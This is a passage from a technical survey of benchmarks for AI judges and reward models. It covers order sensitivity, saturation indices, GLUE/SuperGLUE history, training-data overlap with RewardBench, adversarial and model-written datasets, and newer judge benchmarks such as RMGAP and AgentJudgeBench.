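On JudgeBench, the rate at which judges changed their verdicts fell by 42 to 48% in each case, within two years. This is close to the improvement on SQuAD's distracting sentences between 2017 and 2019. The strongest judges rarely changed their verdicts, with rates of 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, two of the three newer judges were slightly less stable than the older ones.

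This is probably because JudgeBench's pairs have a right answer. A judge that can solve the problem doesn't need to choose by position, so judges become more stable as they become more capable. On MT-Bench, judges choose the answer people would prefer, and when the two answers are about equally good, a more capable judge may have no better reason to choose between them than a weaker one. Results from CodeJudgeBench, where the answers can also be checked, fit this explanation. Average accuracy rose from 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 80% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was also the least sensitive to order.

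Reward models show less sign of progress. Zang and colleagues tested three successive versions of Skywork-Reward, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the chat pairs, the first version lost significant confidence under eight of the ten changes, and the second and third under six each. The two larger versions, with 27 billion parameters, had no significant losses, so size may matter more than a newer training recipe. Many reward models stay small because developers have to run them on huge numbers of answers during training. These small models may therefore keep their weaknesses longer than the large prompted judges do.

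## Saturation: when scores stop telling models apart

Stress tests can reveal differences between judges that headline accuracy misses. On a saturated benchmark, the leading models' headline scores are too close together to tell the models apart. This happened to one entailment benchmark after another between 2017 and 2021, and RewardBench is now in much the same state. The leading models still have room to improve on RewardBench 2. It is harder to tell whether JudgeBench is saturated, because papers score it in different ways.

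### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, which better models may end.

Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n items. The standard error of the gap is

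SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α],

and the index is

exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²).

It equals 1 when the top five are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. With α = 1, the noise term is the textbook standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate their comparison.

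The five best scores in Malik and colleagues' results for RewardBench 2 run from 84.1% to 79.5%. With 1,865 items, n^0.5 is about 43.2, so the standard error is √[(0.841 × 0.159 + 0.795 × 0.205) / 43.2], or 0.083. The gap of 0.046 between the highest and lowest of these scores is 0.55 standard errors, which gives a saturation index of 0.73. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation from 0.7 to 0.9 "high".

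With α = 1, however, the standard error is only 0.013, the gap is 3.6 standard errors, and the index is about 0.000002 ("very low"). Whether RewardBench 2 counts as saturated therefore depends on a constant that the researchers chose for convenience. In their check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin, out of five, when α changed from 0.5 to 1, but the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring any one saturated. A Stanford database lists RewardBench 2 as not saturated.

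The formula also assumes that two models make their mistakes independently. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench. With that much correlation, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores would be about a quarter smaller, so an item-by-item comparison can separate models that appear tied under the formula.

Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend in the simple comparison was not statistically significant. Keeping test items private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks did this. Benchmarks with larger test sets had lower index values, partly because the formula includes the number of items. If RewardBench 2 had four times as many items and the same five scores, its index would fall from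 0.73 to 0.54.

### Why scores level off

Scores may level off because models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news in that case, provided the benchmark was a valid test.

Scores may also level off because the labels are unreliable or the task has no single right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. Some of the missing information, such as a user's preferences, could in principle be supplied. The rest has no fixed value, because the right output depends on taste. Majumdar applied the saturation index to benchmarks of different kinds. The saturated maths benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had scores bunched well below the maximum. Ambiguity could be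 limiting the writing scores, but they could also have stalled temporarily, until better models raise them.

Contamination can push scores towards the maximum without any gain in ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats it as a problem separate from saturation, but one that speeds saturation up. If models have memorised many of the items, most of the useful information comes from the few still-difficult items that no model saw in training. Overfitting to a benchmark's recurring patterns has a similar effect, even when the training data contains none of the test items.

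### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Alex Wang, Samuel Bowman and colleagues launched GLUE in April 2018. It averages a model's scores on nine language tasks. Four are forms of entailment, including MultiNLI and a set of pairs from the RTE challenges. The best score at launch was 70.0.

Nikita Nangia and Bowman measured human performance the following year. For each task, crowd workers read brief instructions and 20 examples, then labelled test items. The majority answer of five workers counted as the human answer, and the average score was 87.1. Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts and had little practice. By early July 2019, XLNet had reached 88.4.

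The average hides how uneven the result was.

| GLUE task | People | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched genres | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| RTE | 93.6% | 86.3% |
| Pronoun puzzles recast as entailment | 95.9% | 90.4% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| Whether two Quora questions are duplicates | 80.4% | 90.3% |

When XLNet passed people on the GLUE average, it was still behind them on three of the four entailment tasks. Its lead came largely from the Quora task, where it was 12 points ahead on the average of accuracy and F1. Without that task, people would have averaged 89.2 and XLNet 89.1. XLNet had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled Quora pairs, so it could learn what that dataset counts as a duplicate, while the workers who set the human score had seen 20 examples. Its lead on the task may reflect better knowledge of how the pairs were labelled as much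 as better reading.

Wang and colleagues replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE in 2019. They wrote that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, although language understanding still had a long way to go. SuperGLUE has eight tasks, two of them entailment tasks. Its human baseline of 89.8 combines published estimates for some tasks with new answers from crowd workers who had practised first. The best BERT-based system scored 71.5 at launch, and a group of DeBERTa models passed the human baseline in January 2021 with 90.3.

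DeBERTa outscored people on the three reading-comprehension tasks and scored slightly below them on the other five, including both entailment tasks. Its developers at Microsoft said it had by no means reached human-level understanding, because people can use what they know from other tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration. The scores showed that a trained model could match briefly trained crowd workers on average on data like its training data, but BERT's failure on HANS had already shown that such results might not hold on other data.

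### The last mistakes on MultiNLI

When models do well on a benchmark, their remaining errors can show whether the models or the labels are at fault. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI items on which Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, disagreed with the official label. All 40 were open to interpretation. In one, the premise is that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of the 100 people who labeled this item for ChaosNLI, 69 chose the official label, contradiction, and 31 chose neutral, as the model did. On another item, the model gave the same answer as 66 of the 100 people and was still marked wrong.

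The examples that Madaan and colleagues print come from ChaosNLI's disputed items, so the 40 verdicts may not be a random sample of the model's errors. If they were, finding no clear mistakes among them would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of all its errors were clear mistakes. Checking only the errors also misses cases where a bad label makes a doubtful verdict look correct. In one case, the model's answer matched the official label but not the most common human answer.

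Replacing the official labels with ChaosNLI's majority labels raised the model's accuracy on the disputed MultiNLI items from 64.0% to 69.7%. The official labels therefore explain some of the shortfall, but the model still disagreed with the majority on about three items in ten. Madaan and colleagues question whether a model should side with the majority on such items.

Saturation also doesn't fully explain why developers stopped reporting entailment scores, because some entailment benchmarks could still tell models apart. GPT-3's developers reported low scores on part of Adversarial NLI, a deliberately difficult set, and concluded that entailment was hard for general-purpose models. Four years later, Madaan and colleagues tested models on five entailment benchmarks and found that all but AlphaNLI still clearly separated larger models from smaller ones. No model they tested exceeded 70% on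 Adversarial NLI. They also found that contamination had almost no effect on the scores of two models they trained themselves.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The best reward model scored a little over 80% on RewardBench when Lambert and colleagues released it in March 2024. By September, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had reached 93.8%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 97.6% for a later Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, on the 70% of items the study set aside for evaluation.

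Prompted judges have clustered at slightly lower scores. In *JudgeProfile*, nine of the 21 judges scored between 92.1% and 93.1% on 1,120 RewardBench pairs. The top five were within 0.8 points of one another, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 2 points. The saturation index for these scores is 0.98 with α = 0.5 and 0.59 with α = 1, both far higher than RewardBench 2's at the same α.

Yet the nine judges differ in quality. On 154 JudgeBench pairs, their scores ranged from 66.9% for Llama 4 Maverick to 93.5% for Kimi-K3. Those two judges' RewardBench scores differ by only one point.

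Models' answers to saturated items can also contain information that the scores leave out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took items that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and collected newer models' correct solutions to them. An AI judge compared these solutions in pairs, and the paper used its verdicts to predict how the newer models would do on harder items. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. But the method failed in some periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method also needs text to compare, and a standard reward model outputs only a score.

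The leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Much of that drop comes from having three wrong answers instead of one. If the comparisons were independent, a model that wins 95% of single comparisons would win all three about 86% of the time (0.95³). *CLM-as-a-Judge* also scores RewardBench 2 as ordinary pairs, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the extra wrong answers from the rest of the drop.

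| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 as pairs | RewardBench 2, one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 97.6% | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 75.8% | 67.5% |

The new material lowered these judges' scores by 2 to 4 points, and the change of format lowered them by another 7 to 10. RewardBench 2 leaves the leaders more room to improve, but these results suggest that its pairs are only a little harder than the old ones.

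Some domains had little room for improvement even at launch. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 98.4% in Focus and 96.7% in Safety, but 66.3% in precise instruction following. An average of 84.1% therefore combines domains where the leading models score nearly the same with domains where they still differ.

### Training data that overlapped with RewardBench

Contamination was also a concern for RewardBench. Skywork had trained its 2024 models on about 82,000 preference pairs, which it published. In October 2024 it released a cleaned version of the data, having removed 4,957 pairs (about 6%) because their prompts overlapped heavily with RewardBench's. It then released new models trained on the cleaned data.

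The new models scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the originals, rising from 93.8% to 94.3% for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 92.5% to 93.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, the new models should have done worse. On RewardBench 2, which didn't exist when Skywork built either dataset, Malik and colleagues measured 75.8% for the original larger model and 75.3% for its replacement. All of these differences are small enough to be chance.

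The overlap probably added little or nothing, perhaps because a shared prompt doesn't reveal the label when the two answers are different. The comparison is imperfect because two training runs can differ by half a point for other reasons. It also doesn't test other ways preference data can resemble a benchmark, such as boxed results in maths solutions.

### How high JudgeBench scores have risen

In Tan and colleagues' original JudgeBench tests, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 75.4%. Both scores are well above chance, which is 25% for a prompted judge, not 50%. JudgeBench's history is often summarised as a rise from near chance, which is misleading. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, repeats that strong models such as GPT-4o did only marginally better than random guessing.

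By 2026 the scores were clearly higher, but the highest did not come from the standard test. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge a library of criteria and checking tools to consult. It also lists the score of a rival method from *Open Rubric System* (2026), in which a judge writes criteria for each comparison.

| Judge | Date | Score | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
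| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 56.6% | 350 pairs |
| o1-preview | October 2024 | 75.4% | 350 pairs |
| Qwen3.5-27B | June 2026 | 80.8% | Standard procedure |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | June 2026 | 85.2% | Standard procedure |
| Open Rubric System with Qwen3.5-27B | June 2026 | 93.1% | Customised procedure |
| Kimi-K3 | September 2026 | 93.5% | 154 pairs |

Chen and colleagues attribute the 93.1% score partly to the customised procedure behind it. When they gave their own system the same kind of item-specific material, its score with Qwen3.5-27B rose from 82.1% to 89.7%. Adding such material and general criteria to an ordinary judge's prompt raised that judge's score from 80.8% to 86.6%.

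A judge's score also depends on how contradictory verdicts are counted. *Open Rubric System* runs each pair in both orders and calls a disagreement a tie, whereas JudgeBench's own rule counts it as wrong. For example, a judge might be right in both orders on 80% of pairs, wrong in both on 6%, and inconsistent on 14%. It would score 80% if the inconsistent pairs count as wrong, 87% if they earn half a point, and 93% if they are left out.

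Kimi-K3's 93.5% comes from a held-out quarter of the pairs in *JudgeProfile*, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. *JudgeProfile* also reports 88.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, while *Skill-RM* reports 80.8%. Other papers use different setups. *JudgePanel* (2026) combines the pairs made from GPT-4o's and Claude's answers into a set of 620 and leaves out verdicts its program can't read, while *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses a smaller subset and limits the length of the judge's output.

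RewardBench 2 has the same problem. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties domain and reserves 500 items for developing its method, which leaves 1,263 of the 1,865 items. *JudgeProfile* turns the benchmark into pairs and reports 94.4% for Kimi-K3. This is equivalent to the top score of 84.1% in Malik and colleagues' results, despite being ten points higher, if we treat the pairs as independent, because the usual test requires a model to prefer the right answer to three wrong ones and 0.944³ is 84.1%. *Skill-RM* scored 85.0% on the usual test, so progress since 2025 has been slower than the 94.4% suggests.

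JudgeBench scores have still risen a great deal. A 27-billion-parameter model now beats the 2024 leader under the standard procedure, and Subramanian's 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that the strongest judges are above 90%. At that level, 350 pairs are too few to distinguish judges a point or two apart, whatever the scoring rule.

### How fast the two fields moved

Different benchmarks start from different scores, so the table compares how much of the distance to a perfect score the leaders covered.

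| Benchmark | First score | Later score | Time | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 70.0 (April 2018) | 88.4 (July 2019) | 15 months | 61% |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 (May 2019) | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 months | 66% |
| RewardBench | Just over 80% (March 2024) | 93.8% (September 2024) | 6 months | About two thirds |
| JudgeBench, standard procedure | 75.4% (October 2024) | 85.2% (June 2026) | 20 months | 40% |

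Scores rose fastest on RewardBench, and they rose more slowly on JudgeBench than on either entailment-era benchmark. Judge benchmarks are therefore not all saturating at the same speed. RewardBench was the first benchmark of its kind, so its scores may have risen quickly because developers made easy improvements that nobody had had a reason to make before.

A fast rise in scores shows that models got better at producing the benchmark's labels, but not how they did it. GLUE's scores jumped when developers began pretraining models such as BERT on large amounts of text, which brought real gains in ability. The same models also learned the shortcuts in MultiNLI. The speed of the rise doesn't distinguish ability from shortcuts, because a better model may learn both faster.

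Results on other tests are more informative. In *JudgeProfile*, the judges that do best on JudgeBench also tend to do well on the checkable half of PPE, where Kimi-K3 scored 80.9% and Mistral-Small-24B 54.5%. This is some evidence that memorised labels don't explain the rise in JudgeBench scores, although the two benchmarks share a source of questions. Response length is also unlikely to explain it, since a rule in *CLM-as-a-Judge* that used only length scored 44% on RewardBench and 47% on JudgeBench. The simplest explanation for both the rise and the shrinking order effects on JudgeBench is that newer models can solve more of the problems themselves. If so, judges should improve much less where there is no problem to solve.

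### Human preferences near 60%

The prediction holds fairly well on datasets whose labels record human preferences. The table compares the judge with the highest average score in *JudgeProfile* to a much weaker one. The last column gives the stronger judge's result after the researchers fitted weights to its comparisons of 87 attributes, the same method that produced the misleading jump on RM-Bench.

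| Dataset | Mistral-Small-24B | Kimi-K3 | Kimi-K3, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (checkable) | 61.7% | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit) | 61.1% | 59.6% | 68.9% |
| Arena-Expert (votes on expert prompts) | 55.7% | 59.0% | 62.4% |
| Arena-Human (votes on general prompts) | 59.4% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| HH (crowd workers) | 60.6% | 64.2% | 65.1% |
| MT-Bench (mostly graduate students) | 69.1% | 72.8% | 81.2% |

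Kimi-K3 is 32 points ahead on JudgeBench but only 3 to 5 points ahead on most of the preference sets, and slightly behind on SHP. On four other sets of human labels, including PPE's votes, it scored between 69% and 76%, so 60% isn't a limit on every preference set, but even the highest of these scores is far below 90%.

Scores bunched at 60% meet only half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation. The other half depends on how high a score the labels allow, which nobody has measured directly for most of these sets. The fitted weights give a rough lower bound on that maximum. On SHP they raised Kimi-K3's score by 9 points, so the labels contain regularities that the judge's verdicts don't reflect. These regularities may be habits of Reddit voters that have little to do with quality. The judges could also declare ties and the fitted formula couldn't, which may account for some of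 the gains. On HH the weights added less than a point, as one would expect if most of the remaining disagreement came from differences between annotators, though a simple formula with 87 attributes could also miss whatever the annotators had in common.

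## Replacing a saturated benchmark with harder examples

When a benchmark is saturated, researchers usually build a harder one. The surest way to get low scores is adversarial collection, which means writing or keeping examples because a particular model gets them wrong. Starting in 2019, entailment researchers tried this, along with automatic filtering and machine-written examples. Makers of judge benchmarks now face the same choices, and an added problem is that they often use the models they want to test to build the benchmark.

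### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers received a passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a live model would misclassify. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then labelled each hypothesis the model had misclassified, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed.

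One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger target model on the new data and started again. The last three rows of the table show the accuracy of models trained on all three rounds plus older entailment data. Chance accuracy is 33%.

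| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models, with more training data |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Hypotheses that fooled the target and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

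The test sets contain only items that fooled the target model, so the BERT model targeted in round 1 scores zero on that round. The choice of target also seems to affect the ranking of other models. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6 points on round 1, but trailed it by 2 and 4 points on the two rounds where writers had tried to fool RoBERTa.

The clues in SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses didn't help on Adversarial NLI. A hypothesis-only model trained on those two datasets scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. But when the training data included Adversarial NLI, a hypothesis-only model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. On rounds 2 and 3, this was within 3 points of the RoBERTa model that also read the passages. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the test is, but new clues in the hypotheses could also account for most of RoBERTa's margin over chance on those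 rounds.

RoBERTa may also have learned the writers' habits. It scored 53.7% on the whole test but 49.7% on items by writers whose work was not in the training data. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible. But a RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31% on both the whole test and the new writers' items, so those items don't seem to be inherently harder.

GPT-3 scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI in 2020, and *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) cites this as evidence that models were still far from human performance. The larger models that Madaan and colleagues tested on round 3 in November 2024 far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT when the prompt included a few worked examples, but they scored no higher than 70%. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and the leading models of 2026 probably score higher. Even so, Adversarial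 NLI has lasted much longer than GLUE did.

### Filtering out the easy items

Writing new items is slow. A verified item took almost six minutes on average in round 2 of Adversarial NLI. AFLite, an algorithm introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), instead removes easy items from an existing dataset. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI in four steps.

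1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, and use it to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of those lists, and have each one predict the labels of the examples it hasn't seen.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the most predictable examples and repeat with the rest.

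An example that 45 of 50 classifiers label correctly scores 0.9 and will probably be removed. Nobody has to know which clue the classifiers used, as they would to build a challenge set such as HANS.

The strictest filter cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random 92,000 pairs lowered it only to 88.3%, so the smaller size wasn't the main cause. A hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which suggests that the filter removed many of the clues in the hypotheses. Training on a more lightly filtered version also helped on HANS, where accuracy on the non-entailed items that test the subsequence rule rose from 28% to 46%.

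But people's accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may remove items that are simply easy. RoBERTa was ahead of people before the filtering and 15 points behind afterwards, partly because the filter kept the items that were hard for RoBERTa-based classifiers. If the researchers had kept the items that one person found hard, that person would have scored badly instead.

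Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested adversarial filtering on evaluation data alone, using 18 models as the adversary. Most of these models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary, and the filter kept a disproportionate number of items on which annotators had disagreed. Comparisons on the filtered set therefore depend heavily on the least reliable labels. Phang and colleagues don't rule the method out, but they point out that rankings will also be noisy whenever every model is close to chance.

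### Items written by a model and labelled by people

*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write new items, a job usually given to crowd workers. It started with MultiNLI items on which a model's confidence had fluctuated during training, and grouped each with four similar ones. GPT-3 then wrote new items in the same pattern. For example, a pair about a 5% chance that a part is free of defects led to the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". A filter kept the half of the new items on which the model's predictions had varied most. Two crowd workers labelled each of these and could also revise it, but only 3.5% of the 107,885 items in the final set are revised versions.

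RoBERTa did better on eight other test sets when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. Its HANS score rose from 78% to 89%, and its Adversarial NLI score from 32% to 41%. WANLI's labels were also harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size.

The examples GPT-3 wrote contained their own clues to the correct label. A classifier that saw only the premise scored 42.9% on them, whereas in MultiNLI the premise alone doesn't help predict the label because each premise appears with all three labels. Words such as "second" and "was" also correlated with particular labels for no obvious reason. In early trials, workers who revised examples heavily often reintroduced the familiar artifacts, so giving people more freedom to revise didn't solve the problem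 either.

The human labels were essential because many of the intended labels were wrong. The filter kept equal numbers of intended entailments, neutral items and contradictions, but people labeled only 15% of the final set as contradictions. More than half of GPT-3's intended contradictions must therefore have received another label or been discarded.

### What Bowman and Dahl want from a benchmark

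In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that the standard benchmarks had failed, but argue that collecting a model's mistakes doesn't fix them. They set four requirements for benchmarks.

- **Validity.** A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. The items must cover the full range of language the task involves and be free enough of artifacts that shortcuts can't produce near-human scores.
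- **Reliable labels.** The makers should remove careless errors and either drop disputed items or score them in a way that allows for disagreement.
- **Statistical power.** The test must be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter. A few thousand items can detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.
- **No reward for harmful bias.** A model shouldn't gain points by relying on social stereotypes.

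Their case against adversarial selection rests mainly on validity, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A valid test covers all the skills a task needs.
2. Keeping only the items that one model fails removes the skills that model has already mastered.
3. A new model may lack some of those skills, and the test won't notice.
4. So a model can do well by making different mistakes from the target's, without making fewer.

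The size of this effect depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of items wrong, and their errors have correlation r. On a test made only of A's mistakes, B's error rate is

0.1 + 0.9r.

In Kohli's study, the average correlation between judges' errors on RewardBench was 0.44. With that correlation, B gets about half the items right and A gets none, although they are equally good. A less accurate model can even outscore a more accurate one. A model with 80% accuracy whose errors are independent of A's would score 80% on this test, while a model with 95% accuracy that fails only on items A also fails would score 50%.

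I find premise 2 the strongest part.

 The selection removes mastered skills by definition, whereas premise 3 matters only if new models really do lose skills that older ones had.

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary benchmarks. For instance, experts could fill gaps in a crowdsourced set, or workers could earn a bonus for avoiding overused words. This is expensive. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

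### The case for a moving target

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a web platform on which people try to fool current models over repeated rounds. They argue that the worst case is much more interesting than the average case, because a system must handle the worst case once people depend on it. In their fourth round of entailment data, writers tried to fool two models with different architectures, a choice meant to limit the influence of any one model. Other people then verified the items.

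Repeated rounds may also make better training data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) studies the effect of collecting data over many rounds, and Phang and colleagues report that models trained on such data did better. They also cite evidence that adversarial training data can lower performance on ordinary data from other sources.

The worst-case argument is especially relevant to reward models, since training can exploit their mistakes. But a fixed set of items that fooled last year's model doesn't measure a new model's worst case. Kiela and colleagues propose measuring it by how often people can fool each model when they interact with it directly. Bowman and Dahl similarly think that contests comparing how hard several systems are to fool could usefully supplement an ordinary benchmark. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the items from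 such a contest make a good standard test.

### Harder comparisons for judges

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, an early attempt at a harder benchmark for AI judges. RewardBench later reused its deliberately misleading answers. Performance on LLMBar varied between judges, contrary to what earlier tests had suggested, and even the best judges had substantial room to improve. Better prompts narrowed the gap between AI judges and people.

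RewardBench 2 lowered scores by offering four answers instead of two, but the number of answers can also change which judge scores highest, as the benchmark of research reports described below illustrates.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead changed what the benchmark tests. They argue that existing benchmarks assume a single standard for a good answer, while users want different things. Each of their 1,097 items has four answers to the same request, written in different styles, and four prompts that each make a different answer the best one. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while a longer, chatty one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

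With this design, a reward model that ignored the prompt would choose correctly for exactly one prompt in four, so clues in the answers alone can't raise accuracy above chance. The best of 24 models chose correctly 49% of the time. Corrected for chance, that is (0.49 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.32. The best accuracy on pairs was 70%, or 0.40 after correction, so having four options doesn't fully explain the low scores.

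Shared wording between a prompt and an answer could still be a clue. A language model wrote each prompt after reading all four answers, and it may have reused words from the one it was meant to favour. Word overlap would then help a judge pick that answer, as it helped models on some entailment datasets.

### Judges for tools, research reports and web pages

Other new benchmarks test judges on specialised work. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, cover agents that call software tools. An agent must choose the right tools, fill in their inputs and call them in the right order. Six judges marked such plans on four criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each, and a program marked the same plans against a reference. The judge's agreement with the program on each criterion is

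1 − |program's mark − judge's mark|.

All six judges, whatever their size, scored between 77% and 82% on the hardest requests without the reference. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling. Showing judges the reference didn't always help, and it lowered GPT-5.4's overall agreement by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

The marking may explain part of the ceiling. The researchers made requests harder by making them vaguer while keeping the same reference plan, so a reasonable alternative could count as wrong. The program also compares the order of calls position by position. If an agent adds one harmless check before three correct steps, those steps are each one place late, and the program gives the agent zero for order. A judge that accepts the order gets zero agreement on that criterion. However, in a study of 120 hard records, people agreed with the program on 92.7% of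 marks, which suggests that judges have room to improve.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collects groups of two, three or four research reports on the same question, with similar lengths and fairly close scores. GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs, at 91.9%, but picked the best of three only 60.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on groups of three (91.3%) than on pairs (81.9%). The groups contain different reports, so the number of options may not be the only cause of these differences. The benchmark also has only 33 groups of four, so one verdict moves a score on them by 3 points.

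*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges better evidence. Its dataset has 6,858 pairs of websites made by coding agents, with votes from users who had tried them for at least a minute. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the users 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code, 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot, and 69.1% when an agent had clicked through the site and recorded what happened. GPT 5.6 Luna showed no clear gain. A judge limited to code may look worse than it is, because some failures that are obvious to users, such as a game freezing between scenes, are hard to find in the code.

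### Getting more out of old benchmarks

*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to rank leading models without building new test items. It takes benchmarks on which the models have nearly tied, such as the grade-school maths set GSM8K, and has an AI judge compare their existing answers in a knockout tournament. Another model writes a more detailed checklist after each round. Comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 calls to a model, while SEAL takes about 12. Its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from comparing every pair.

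This shows that SEAL can stand in for full pairwise judging with less computation, but the full comparison also relies on an AI judge, so the agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right. On GSM8K, the original scores and the full pairwise ranking had a correlation of −0.57. If nearly all the final answers are correct, the judge must be ranking by something other than correctness, possibly the clarity of the reasoning or just its style. The method is also a poor fit for saturated judge benchmarks, because a verdict of "A" or "B" leaves little to compare, and ranking the judges would require a trusted judge.

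### When strong models build the tests for strong judges

A model that writes, selects or labels a benchmark's items can pass its blind spots on to the benchmark. Benchmarks differ widely in the role people play in preventing this.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the texts under comparison | Source of the labels | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | Mostly GPT-3 | Crowd workers | Two people per item |
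| RMGAP | Seven language models | The answer each prompt was written to favour | A random 20% of the data |
| AgentJudgeBench | Five language models | A program | 120 records |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | Research agents and language models | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, using detailed criteria | Removal of groups where people completely disagreed |
| Interaction-as-a-Judge (preferences) | Coding agents | Users' votes | Every label is a human vote |

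Using several models is the cheapest safeguard, but it works poorly if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of pairs, and the builders keep only the pairs on which they agree. About 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong if the models' errors are independent, but about 5.5% are wrong if the errors have a correlation of 0.44.

The research-report benchmark may therefore favour judges related to the models that labelled it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is related to one of the labelling models, had the highest average, and GPT-4.1, which is from the same company as the other, was best on pairs. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance, so they are a reason to check the labels but not evidence of bias. The human check helps, but it removed only complete disagreements.

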